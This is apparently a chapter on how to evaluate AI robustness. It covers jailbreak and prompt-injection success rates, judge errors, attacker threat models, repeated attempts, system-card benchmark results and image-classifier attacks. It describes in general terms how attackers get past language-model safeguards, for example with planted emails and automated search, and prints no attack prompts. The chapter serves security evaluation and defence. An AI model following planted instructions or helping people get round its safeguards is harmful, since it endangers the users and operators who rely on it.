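Some jailbreak tests include requests that are not clearly harmful, and a high success rate on those mostly shows that the model answers reasonable questions. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks, in which models had answered between 31% and 52% of them without a jailbreak. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activities, the researchers judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable.

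Even with good requests and a sensible criterion, the judge makes mistakes, and its overall accuracy can hide them, as it did for the malware filter. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels. People had labelled 73 of 330 replies as successful jailbreaks. One judge classified 85.5% of the 330 correctly, but only 64.7% of the replies it flagged were real successes, which works out to 55 of 85.

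Such errors can also make equally safe systems look different. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. On average, the tester will report

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. Yet the reported success rates are 0.46 and 0.60, because the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are 0.76 and 0.16 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second.

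In most jailbreak research, the *attack success rate* is the share of goals the attacker achieves, where each goal is one forbidden request, rather than the share of attempts that succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another. The first method had 392 replies per request in which to find a success, while the second had one.

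Counting a goal as achieved after a single success magnifies the judge's errors. The best judge in Mu's comparison agreed with people on 95.2% of the 330 replies and wrongly marked 3.9% of the failures as successes. At that rate, 100 failed attempts at one request would produce about four false successes, and the tester would record the goal as achieved.

A search makes this worse because it maximises the judge's score. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers ran attacks that tried as many as 10,000 variations of a request. People then reviewed 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed that 1,437 of them (22%) were. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. People's ratings of how harmful the replies were also did not consistently rise as the searches went on.

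The same researchers tested four other judges and found them little better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with Mu's results. The HarmBench classifier, which appears in both studies, agreed with people on 88.3% of the replies in one of Mu's sets. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it agreed with them on only 45% of one model's replies to unaltered requests and 58% of another's. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of replies, since the lower figures cover only replies that another judge had already marked as harmful, rightly or wrongly. The labels also differ, because people in that study counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the content wouldn't work. The lower figures are probably more relevant to a tester who runs long searches, and she should have people read a sample of the replies her search finds.

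### Goals that nobody named

A fair objection to naming a single attacker goal is that testers may miss other kinds of harm. A tester who counts only forwarded invoices will record a failed attack even if the agent deletes the whole mailbox. WEP's designers had one attacker goal in mind, recovering the secret key, but attackers found many things they could do without the key. Similarly, testers who check only whether a car misreads stop signs can overlook a stop sign lying on the ground.

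If the goal is left open, evaluators must score outcomes like "the agent did something bad", which is hard to do consistently, and nobody can compare the resulting rates. Chouldechova and colleagues direct their criticism at red teaming that produces such rates. They accept that people also attack systems to discover "unknown unknowns", and that one surprising example can be valuable without a percentage.

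Exploration without a fixed goal can complement tests that have one. If a tester who is exploring gets an agent to delete a mailbox, she can record that as a new objective with its own success criterion. In tests with a fixed goal, keeping a full log of the agent's actions takes little effort and lets someone check later for damage that the scoring didn't cover.

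## The attacker's capability

The other half of a threat model is the attacker's capability, meaning what she knows, what she can reach and change, and what resources she has. A tester has to limit all of these, because an attacker who may do anything always succeeds. Carlini and colleagues point out that an unrestricted attacker could flip bits in a neural network's stored weights, interfere with the software that prepares its inputs, or alter a photograph until it shows something else. Every classifier would fail a test that allowed this. The limits can also be too strict, since any classifier would pass a test against an attacker who can't submit any input.

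Let S be the set of inputs that achieve the attacker's objective, and A the set of inputs she is able to submit. A successful attack exists if the two sets overlap:

A ∩ S ≠ ∅

The attacker's access and the changes she may make determine A, while her knowledge and budget determine whether she finds an input that lies in both sets. The WEP attacker could produce one on her first try because she knew the algebra.

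### Knowledge

In a *white-box* test, the attacker has complete knowledge of the model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. With the weights, she can calculate how a change to the input would affect the output before she tries it. In a *black-box* test, she can only send inputs and see what comes back. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides the black-box setting in two. In one version, she sees the model's scores, which are the probabilities it computes for each label or each possible next word. In the other, she sees only the final label or text. The scores help her after a failed attempt because they show whether she came close, while a bare refusal gives her very little information.

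A defence that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box one, since a white-box attacker can ignore its extra knowledge. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence that withstands black-box attackers may still fail against white-box ones. When a defence appears to hold up better against white-box attackers than against black-box ones, this is another case of what Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion.

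Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, even if she can't see the model's weights. Security engineers call this *Kerckhoffs's principle*, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. HMAC follows it, since its specification is public and only the key is secret.

The principle allows a defender to keep some secrets, but Carlini and colleagues set two conditions. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. An HMAC key meets both conditions, as does fresh randomness for each input. A single random vector added to every output fails the second, because anyone who knows what an output should have been can find the vector by subtraction.

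AI products have trouble meeting the same conditions. A developer can easily replace a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions placed before each conversation, but the chatbot may repeat it to a user. Users can't normally read a model's weights, but if the weights leak, the developer can't cheaply train a replacement. A defence that depends on keeping the prompt or the weights secret is therefore weaker than one that depends on a key.

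### Access

Testers have to state the attacker's access separately from her knowledge. A former engineer may know a company's model in detail but have no account, while any customer has an account but may know nothing about the model's design.

Access also differs between the two main attacks on language models. A user who attempts a jailbreak writes to the model directly and sees every reply. Someone who plants an instruction in an email can't write directly to the agent that reads it and doesn't see the agent's replies. If the attack fails, the sender may not learn why. A tester who lets a search program read the agent's replies and revise the planted email 200 times is assuming an attacker with much better access than an ordinary email sender has.

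Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work on AI in industry what outsiders could access. About a third (32.8%) let outsiders send inputs to the model and see its outputs, and a quarter (25.1%) gave them no access at all. Only 4.1% gave outsiders enough access for a white-box attack that alters an input to cause an error. The share rose to 34.6% when the attack did not require the model's weights.

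A quarter of the survey's respondents left at least one of the access questions blank. The researchers did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so the survey provides little evidence about chatbots and agents. It also records the access that companies knowingly give, and an intruder may have more. For instance, 71.6% of respondents said that outsiders could not access their training data, but about one in six of those took more than half of it from public sources, where an outsider might be able to alter it before they collected it.

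### Which inputs the attacker may submit

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five classes by the inputs they may use. Attackers in the first two classes must start from an input somebody else picked, while those in the other three can make one from scratch.

| Class | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | The given input, with changes that nobody can see | None that Gilmer and colleagues found compelling |
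| Content-preserving change | The given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything a person would take for a real input | A banned person gets past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam that still delivers its advertisement, or malware that still runs |
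| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The limit often depends on which people are present and whose side they are on. The pirate's viewers want the stream to get through, so they will accept a visibly worse picture as long as they can follow the fight. Guards at an entrance are against the attacker, so a disguise has to look natural to them as well as fool the camera. If only the camera is there, the attacker is unconstrained. Similarly, a planted email has to look innocent if the user will read it too, but if only the agent reads it, the attacker can write whatever she likes.

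The classes run roughly from least freedom to most, but each class doesn't always include everything in the one before it. For example, a badly distorted boxing stream preserves the content but looks suspicious. The attacker may also face physical limits that the table leaves out. The phone thief can show the camera anything he can make.

Most of the research that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed comes closest to the first class, the one for which they had no example. It usually gives the attacker an ordinary image x and lets her submit any x′ that satisfies

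D(x, x′) ≤ ε

where D measures the distance between two images and ε is a small number. In a common version, no pixel may change by more than ε. The rule is precise, but it is a poor measure of what people notice. If someone shifts a whole photograph sideways by one pixel, few viewers will see the difference, yet for most photographs the distance is large. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety often helps an attacker, for example because she can deny what she did or use the attack for longer. But if a subtle change fails she can try a more obvious one, so subtlety is a preference and not a limit on what she can do.

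An attacker who can change the input more freely may need to know less about the model. Gilmer and colleagues also tested the defence for handwritten digits with a crude and plainly visible alteration that required no access to the model's weights, design or training data. It took a median of six queries to produce an error.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker's budget includes queries, time, money and skill. Queries are the easiest to count. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The formula that Butler and Finelli used for software failures then gives the chance of at least one success in k attempts:

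1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 1%, the attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, a 63% chance in 100, and a 99.3% chance in 500. If a developer reports that 1% of attacks succeed, most persistent attackers may therefore still get through.

Attempts are rarely independent, because an attacker can learn from her failures. Let pᵢ be the chance that attempt i succeeds if all the earlier ones have failed. The chance of at least one success is then

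1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

If an attacker starts with a 1% chance of success per attempt and learns enough from each failure to add one percentage point, she has a 43% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, more than four times the chance of an attacker who never improves. Within 20 attempts, her chance is 90%.

Differences between targets have the opposite effect. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting into each of ten mailboxes at every attempt, and no chance of getting into 90 others, her average success rate on a single attempt is 1%. After 100 attempts on each of the 100 mailboxes, she will almost certainly have got into the ten weak ones and none of the others, a success rate of about 10%. Applying the formula to the 1% average would give 63%.

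Differences between targets probably explain much of the pattern in *system cards*, the documents in which developers report their tests of a model. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives prompt-injection results on a benchmark it built with the security company Gray Swan, the British and American government AI institutes, and other developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Its developers chose attacks that had worked on several models. The last column below applies the formula to the single-attempt rates.

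| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Within 15, if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

All three models did better over 15 attempts than the formula predicts. The gap was much wider for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, over a longer series of attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been 99%.

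Anthropic's table compares developers less precisely than its decimal places imply, because Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards but reached the others through their public services, which may have had some. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises results that Gray Swan has since published itself. In those results, the share of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia.

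Another of Anthropic's tests shows that some targets can be much easier to attack than others. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which Claude Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, with extended thinking on and no extra safeguards. It succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15 out of 2,800, all in the same scenario. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about nine of the 14 scenarios would have had at least one success. An attacker who can choose her target would choose the vulnerable scenario, where her success rate is about 7.5% per attempt.

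The same model can also resist attacks much better in one setting than in another. VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th, again without safeguards.

A defender can also limit the number of attempts. Suppose the operator notices a share d of failed attempts and permanently shuts out whoever made them. However many attempts the attacker plans, her chance of ever succeeding is

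p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 1% and d = 5%, her chance of success is about 17%, whereas without detection she would succeed eventually. The formula assumes that she can't come back under another name, but she often can if all she needs is an email address.

Query limits vary widely in practice. Grosse and colleagues compared their respondents' answers with the number of queries that published black-box attacks needed to make a model misclassify an input.

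| Queries an outsider may send | Published attacks that needed this many | Respondents who set this limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | – | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |

The remaining 19.1% did not answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research concentrates on a middle range of query limits that companies seldom use. The mismatch is smaller than that suggests, because an attack that needs a few hundred queries also works where the limit is higher or absent. The last four rows, which cover these cases, add up to about 29% of respondents, although a few in the 100-to-1,000 row may set the limit too low for this attack.

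### Grading the attacker

Two attackers who each send 100 queries can differ widely in skill and equipment. Security evaluators who use the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying products such as smart cards, have long rated an attack's *attack potential* by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity to access the product, and equipment it requires. They give points for each factor, and the total places the attack in a band such as basic, moderate or high. A certificate can then state that a product resists attackers up to a given band.

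Because the evaluators add the points, an attack that takes months with ordinary tools can end up in the same band as one that takes a day with rare equipment. A single total is convenient for certification, although the number of points given to time relative to equipment is a convention. A company that knows its likely attackers can learn more from the separate scores, since a criminal gang, for example, may have plenty of time but no laboratory.

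Nevo, Karpur and colleagues graded attackers instead of attacks in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND on how developers can prevent the theft of their models. Its five levels of "operational capacity" range from amateurs and opportunistic criminals to top-priority operations by the institutions with the strongest cyber capabilities. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's company, the researchers identified 38 distinct routes to the weights and estimated how feasible each would be for each category of attacker. They then proposed five security levels, each with its own set of protections.

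A developer can use this scale to say that its protections should stop a criminal gang but not a leading intelligence agency, which is more informative than calling them "strong". The feasibility ratings are expert estimates, so they can't replace a test. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later applied the five attacker levels to the ideas behind AI models, which a person can sometimes reveal in a short conversation. It lists 44 routes to obtaining those ideas, and the same attacker would have different options if she were after something else.

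Weight theft also changes the attacker's capability in every later attack. Someone with a copy of the weights has white-box knowledge and no query limit, and the developer can't monitor her failed attempts or cut off her access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that people can cheaply remove the safeguards from models whose weights are public, and that the developer can't repair weaknesses in copies it no longer hosts.

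AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts take to defeat them. It compared two models from leading developers, released six months apart, by timing the search for a universal jailbreak for requests related to biological misuse. AISI defines a universal jailbreak as one that works across a range of malicious requests. Finding one took 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. AISI had still found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, so the later model's safeguards made an attack take longer but did not prevent it.

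Expert hours are easier to understand than a success rate, but they depend on who does the work, what is already known, which model is attacked and what is requested. For the first model, the experts found and applied a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. For the second, they had to develop a new jailbreak. If they had published it, the next attacker might have needed only minutes. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours to develop something similar, but gives no figure. Its experts also found that the time varied widely between model developers, and that it was often much easier to get the same model to answer requests outside biology.

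### How strong should the supposed attacker be?

Nasr and colleagues do not limit the attacker's computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. They see this as standard practice in security. In their view, a defence that can be broken in 24 hours on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors should not be called secure. They make an exception for defences like good ciphers, which would take more computation to break than anyone can perform. With no limit on the attacker's computing power, they got past 12 published defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time.

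Gilmer and colleagues argue that limits on the attacker should come from real systems and real attackers. They praise an earlier spam filter whose designers noticed that spammers were misspelling telltale words and built the filter to handle this, even though a sufficiently determined spammer could still get past it. They also think a malware classifier can be worth having even if an expert could fool it, as long as it catches unsophisticated attackers or makes evasion cost more than it earns. Grosse and colleagues similarly conclude that research is often "too generous" to attackers, and suggest that threat models should account for costs, since people attack when they expect to gain more than they spend.

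Some of this disagreement disappears when access and computing power are treated separately. Grosse and colleagues object mainly to assumptions about access, such as the share of training data an attacker can alter or the number of queries she can send. Nasr and colleagues remove the limit on computing power but still distinguish three levels of knowledge and access. A tester could satisfy both by assuming an attacker who has a large computer but sees only the model's final text. The conflict returns if the operator allows only 50 queries, because the attacker can't use her computing power on a system that has stopped responding. She could use it to attack a similar model of her own, but what works there may not work on the target.

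The unlimited attacker is the better choice for someone proposing a new defence. If the defence survives a serious attempt by such an attacker, weaker attackers are unlikely to defeat it, and the result won't go out of date when computing gets cheaper. If the defence fails, its designers learn that the idea is unsound, but a company still doesn't know whether its own likely attackers could defeat it.

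The company needs realistic limits to decide what a defence is worth. Suppose a defence lowers a classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs by a and raises its accuracy on attackers' inputs by b. If attackers supply a share q of all inputs, and every error costs the same, the defence reduces the total number of errors when

q > a / (a + b)

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defence for image classifiers was worth using only if attackers of the assumed type were present at least 7.1% of the time. Goodfellow argues in the same paper that assuming no attacker is ever present is usually too optimistic, while assuming one is always present is usually too pessimistic. How often attackers are present is hard to estimate, and it may increase as soon as they hear that the system has a weakness.

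Assuming realistic limits on an attacker can also introduce errors that assuming an unlimited attacker avoids. WEP's designers, for example, wrongly thought they knew what an attacker would do. A limit based on today's attackers may be too low next year, particularly if somebody publishes a tool that lets a novice repeat an expert's work. Testers who mix generous and realistic assumptions therefore have to state which is which. Anthropic calls the threat model in its automated tests "deliberately permissive", because the attacker trains on the same scenarios it will face and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. In the coding tests, however, the automated attacker had trained against earlier models, not Claude Opus 5, so in that respect it was weaker than a real attacker who could practise on the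 released product.

Testers can report the success rate for several numbers of attempts, as Anthropic does for one, ten and 15. A shop whose agent blocks a sender after one suspicious email can use the one-attempt figure. A ministry that expects a patient attacker should use the 15-attempt figure and assume that the true risk is higher, because the benchmark's attacks came from a fixed list and a real attacker would write new ones.

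## The same inputs tested by sampling and by search

Edge-case tests and adversarial tests usually differ both in their inputs and in how the tester picks them. An edge-case test might use a photograph of a cat in fog, while an adversarial test might use a photograph altered to fool the classifier. If the classifier gets only one right, either difference could be the reason. To find out how much the picking matters, a tester has to keep the set of allowed inputs the same and vary only how she chooses from it.

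### The average case and the worst case

Let C be the set of changes a tester may make to a photograph, for example every rotation of up to 30 degrees. She can measure two things:

average case: E_{c∼C} [ P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

worst case: P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(c(x)) = y for every c in C )

The average-case formula underlies ImageNet-C. For each change c, P is the share of photographs x to which the classifier f still gives the correct label y, and E averages that share over changes drawn at random from C. In the worst-case measure, a photograph counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly after every allowed change.

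Researchers also use a slightly different worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich write it as

min_{‖δ‖<b} P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(x + δ) = y )

where δ is a change added to the pixels, ‖δ‖ is its size and b is a small limit. Here the minimum stands outside the P, so the attacker has to pick one change and apply it to every photograph. Suppose there are two photographs and two allowed changes, and each change fools the classifier on a different photograph. The average accuracy is 50%. An attacker who must use one change for both photographs also gets it down to 50%, but one who can pick a change for each photograph gets it down to zero. Most attackers can choose afresh for each input, so the version with "for every c in C" is usually the relevant one.

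### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, ran this comparison on image classifiers now several generations old. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image in each direction. People still recognise the object after these changes, and ordinary photographers make such changes by accident.

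They picked the change for each image in four ways. The simplest was to draw one at random. The second was to draw ten at random and keep the one on which the classifier did worst. The third, a grid search, tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. The fourth started from a random change and took 200 small steps along the gradient, the direction in which a small adjustment to the angle and shift raises the classifier's *loss* fastest. The loss rises as the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability.

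The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet.

| How the change was picked | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One at random | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten at random | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
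| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The MNIST classifier shows the difference between sampling and search most clearly. A tester who tried one random change per digit would report 94% accuracy. With the same classifier and the same allowed changes, a search of the whole grid would find a change that causes an error for 74% of the digits.

The CIFAR-10 classifier fails both tests, but to very different degrees. Rotations and shifts also reduce accuracy more together than separately. Under grid search, accuracy was 66.2% with shifts alone, 24.7% with rotations alone and 2.8% with both. An edge-case tester might check each parameter separately and miss the drop to 2.8%.

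Rotating an image cuts off its corners, which might have removed the part the classifier needed. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by placing the images on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was cut off. Grid search still reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 6.6%.

Ten random tries did less damage than the single-try figure would suggest. If every CIFAR-10 image had the same 60.9% chance of surviving each change, independently, only 0.7% of images would survive all ten, but 20.1% did. On ImageNet, the same calculation gives 1%, but 47.8% survived. Some images are evidently much more resistant to these changes than others.

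Ten tries can also happen by accident. A camera on a moving vehicle takes many pictures of the same object from slightly different angles, and if one wrong label is enough to cause trouble, single-try accuracy is too optimistic even without an attacker. Neighbouring frames resemble one another, so ten frames are probably equivalent to fewer than ten independent tries.

The gradient search shows that a search can be a weak test. It required full access to the classifier's weights and took 200 steps, yet on every dataset it did worse than trying ten random changes. On CIFAR-10 it even left accuracy slightly higher than a single random change did. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many small peaks, with large flat areas in the MNIST plots. Gradient search always climbs, so it gets stuck on the nearest peak. Earlier researchers had found it dependable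 for small changes to individual pixels, but someone who then used it for rotations would have reported 62.7% as worst-case accuracy when the true figure was at most 2.8%.

"At most" applies to the grid as well, because the grid skips the angles and shifts between its points, and a finer one could find more errors. A search that finds no errors rules them out only if it covered every allowed input.

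### Training on random changes

The natural fix is to train the classifier on randomly rotated and shifted images. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on random changes from 60.9% to 90.9%, slightly above the retrained classifier's accuracy on unaltered images (90.0%). Accuracy under grid search rose from 2.8% to 58.9%, so the retrained classifier still got about four images in ten wrong. A tester who only sampled random changes would miss these errors and conclude that rotations and shifts no longer mattered.

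On MNIST, the repair nearly closed the gap between accuracy on random changes (99.4%) and accuracy under grid search (95.8%). On ImageNet, it raised accuracy on random changes from 63.4% to 68.6% but accuracy under grid search only from 31.4% to 32.9%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by ten percentage points.

Engstrom and colleagues did better by adding a weak search to training. For each training image, they drew ten random changes and trained on the one with the highest loss, which made training take about six times as long. Accuracy under grid search rose to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet. When they also trained on a wider range of changes and had the classifier vote over several random versions of each image, accuracy reached 82% and 56%. These gains are large for such a crude search, but an attacker could still cause an error on 44% of ImageNet photographs.

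### How close the nearest error lies

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) explains, mostly through geometry, why a search easily finds errors where sampling random noise finds few.

An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in it. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so its space has n = 3,072 dimensions. A linear classifier divides this space with a flat boundary and gives each side a different label. Suppose a correctly labelled image x₀ is at distance d from the boundary. If noise doesn't change what the picture shows, the error set is everything on the other side of the boundary from x₀.

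Now add Gaussian noise, which means adding to each of the 3,072 numbers an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Whether the noisy image crosses the boundary depends only on how far the noise moves it straight towards the boundary. That movement, the component of the noise in a single direction, is also a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. The error rate μ is the chance that the movement is greater than d:

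μ = Φ(−d/σ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below t. Solving for d gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error lies at a distance of 0.23. The noise moves the image in all 3,072 dimensions at once, so its typical length is much greater, at σ√n = 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54. An attacker who knows the right direction needs a change less than one twentieth as long as the random changes that cause errors 1% of the time. This advantage comes from the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, the typical noise would have length 0.17, which is shorter than the distance to the nearest error.

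A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over 3,072 numbers alters each by about 0.004. If the numbers run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), that is about one step on the 256-level scale that most image files use.

Lowering the classifier's error rate in noise moves the nearest error away from the input very slowly. If engineers cut the rate from 1% to one in a million, the distance to the nearest error grows from 0.23 to about 0.48. A tester would need three million random trials without an error to support the one-in-a-million claim, and the classifier would still have an error less than a tenth as far from the input as the noise she tested.

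Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues measured how well the formula describes them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network made errors 1% of the time, then used gradient search to look for the nearest error. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images fell close to the line the formula predicts. A network trained on attacks departed from the line most, with errors further away than predicted.

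The predicted and found distances match less closely for individual images. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and a targeted search found one at 0.189. An untargeted search found a different error, "indri" (a lemur), at only 0.024. For one CIFAR-10 image, the search found an error about twice as far away as predicted. The distances found by search are upper limits, since a better search might find a closer error.

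The *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* gives a related result without assuming a flat boundary. If noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). With the numbers above, at least half of all noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the classifier. No other boundary shape with the same error rate puts errors farther from the typical noisy image than a flat one does. The theorem does not cover the clean image at the center of the noise, where the evidence comes from Ford and colleagues' measurements.

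### Can edge-case tests show resistance to attack?

Suppose a company's classifier correctly labels every tilted, noisy and foggy photograph in a large test, and the company concludes that nobody can fool it. This conclusion assumes that the true error rate under these conditions is tiny, that a tiny error rate leaves nothing for an attacker to find, and that the attacker is limited to the conditions in the test.

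The company can support the premise about the error rate with enough random samples, but only for the exact conditions it sampled. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier on images with heavy Gaussian noise, and it was 57% accurate. On the public ImageNet-C files, which have the same noise at the same severity, it was 10% accurate. The public files are lightly compressed JPEGs, and the compression alone caused the drop. Most people would struggle to notice the compression, and nobody had designed it to cause errors.

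Rare errors can still be easy to find. If a classifier behaves like the linear one and has an error rate of one in a million, anyone who can compute the direction can easily reach an error. Searching also exposed many more errors in the MNIST classifier, which withstood 94% of single random rotations and shifts but only 26% of grid searches.

Few real attackers have to stay within a tester's list of natural conditions. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained an image classifier on ten kinds of natural change, including noise, blur, rotation and low contrast. They scored robustness as accuracy on changed images divided by accuracy on clean ones, so a score of 1 means the change did not reduce accuracy. The training raised the average score on the natural changes from 0.85 to 0.97. Against a simple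 white-box attack that alters each pixel slightly, the trained classifier scored 0.02, the same as the ordinary one.

The argument does work when the tester can try every input the attacker could submit, but few AI systems have few enough inputs for that. If a form accepts one of 775 settings, she can run all 775 without a clever search, and it makes no difference whether she calls them edge cases or attacks.

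Failing an edge-case test is more informative about attackers than passing one. If random noise already causes errors, an attacker can add random noise. Ford and colleagues therefore recommend noise as a quick check on new defences. They ran it on several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had since broken, and none had improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Those defences had made the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the errors. Testing with random noise doesn't use the gradient, so it still revealed the errors.

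### Can resistance to attack show reliability?

The reverse argument, from search to sampling, is sounder. If a classifier labels a photograph correctly after every change in C, it will also do so after a random change from C. Worst-case accuracy therefore can't exceed average accuracy for any mix of the changes, so a tester doesn't have to know how often each angle occurs in use. The CIFAR-10 classifier trained on the worst of ten changes kept 69.2% accuracy under grid search, so it will get at least 69.2% on any mix of the rotations and shifts in that grid. This guarantee can be very loose, since the same classifier scored 92.4% on random changes.

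To use this argument, the tester has to show that C contains the natural cases she cares about. Her search also has to be thorough enough that finding no errors is good evidence that no input in C causes one. The attacker's objective has to cover every error that matters to users, which for a malware filter includes blocking harmless files.

The condition on C fails for some image classifiers. Engstrom and colleagues also tested an MNIST classifier trained to withstand small changes to individual pixels. Under grid search over rotations and shifts, its accuracy was 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for a standard classifier. On single random rotations and shifts, it scored 88.0% and the standard classifier scored 94.2%. Turning a digit by 20 degrees changes many pixels from black to white, so rotations like this lie far outside the set of small pixel changes. Ford and colleagues tested another MNIST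 classifier trained against small pixel changes. When they turned random pixels black or white, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary classifier. A classifier trained against small changes can resist them by first rounding each pixel to black or white, which erases small changes but doesn't help with larger ones.

MNIST is an unusually easy dataset for such tricks, and results on CIFAR-10 are mixed. The pixel-trained classifier was more accurate than the standard one under grid search over rotations and shifts (6.0% against 2.8%). It was slightly less accurate on random rotations and shifts (58.3% against 60.9%), partly because it was much less accurate on unaltered images (80.2% against 92.6%).

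Ford and colleagues report that the two kinds of robustness tend to improve together, while Laugros and colleagues conclude that they are independent. Their measurements agree more closely than their conclusions seem to. Ford and colleagues found that training on attacks raised average accuracy on the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C from 76.3% to 80.9%, with gains on noise and most kinds of blur. But accuracy fell sharply on some other conditions, from 85% to 55% with the most severe loss of contrast and from 77% to 44% in the thickest fog. Laugros and colleagues' scores for a classifier trained on one common attack show much the same pattern.

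| Natural change | Ordinary training | Trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Shift | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Mean of all ten changes | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The two means are equal because gains and losses cancel out. "Independent" is misleading here, since training on attacks changed nearly every score in the table considerably. Whether the average rises depends on which conditions it includes. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four of blur, where training on attacks helps. Laugros and colleagues kept one of each, because a classifier trained on one kind of noise or blur also coped with the others. They also added shifts, rotations and partly hidden objects. Their experiment was small, with five broad classes of animals, but the choice of conditions is probably the main reason the two conclusions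 differ. An engineer who mounts cameras in a foggy harbour needs the fog result more than either average, and training on attacks made the classifier worse in fog.

### Go programs

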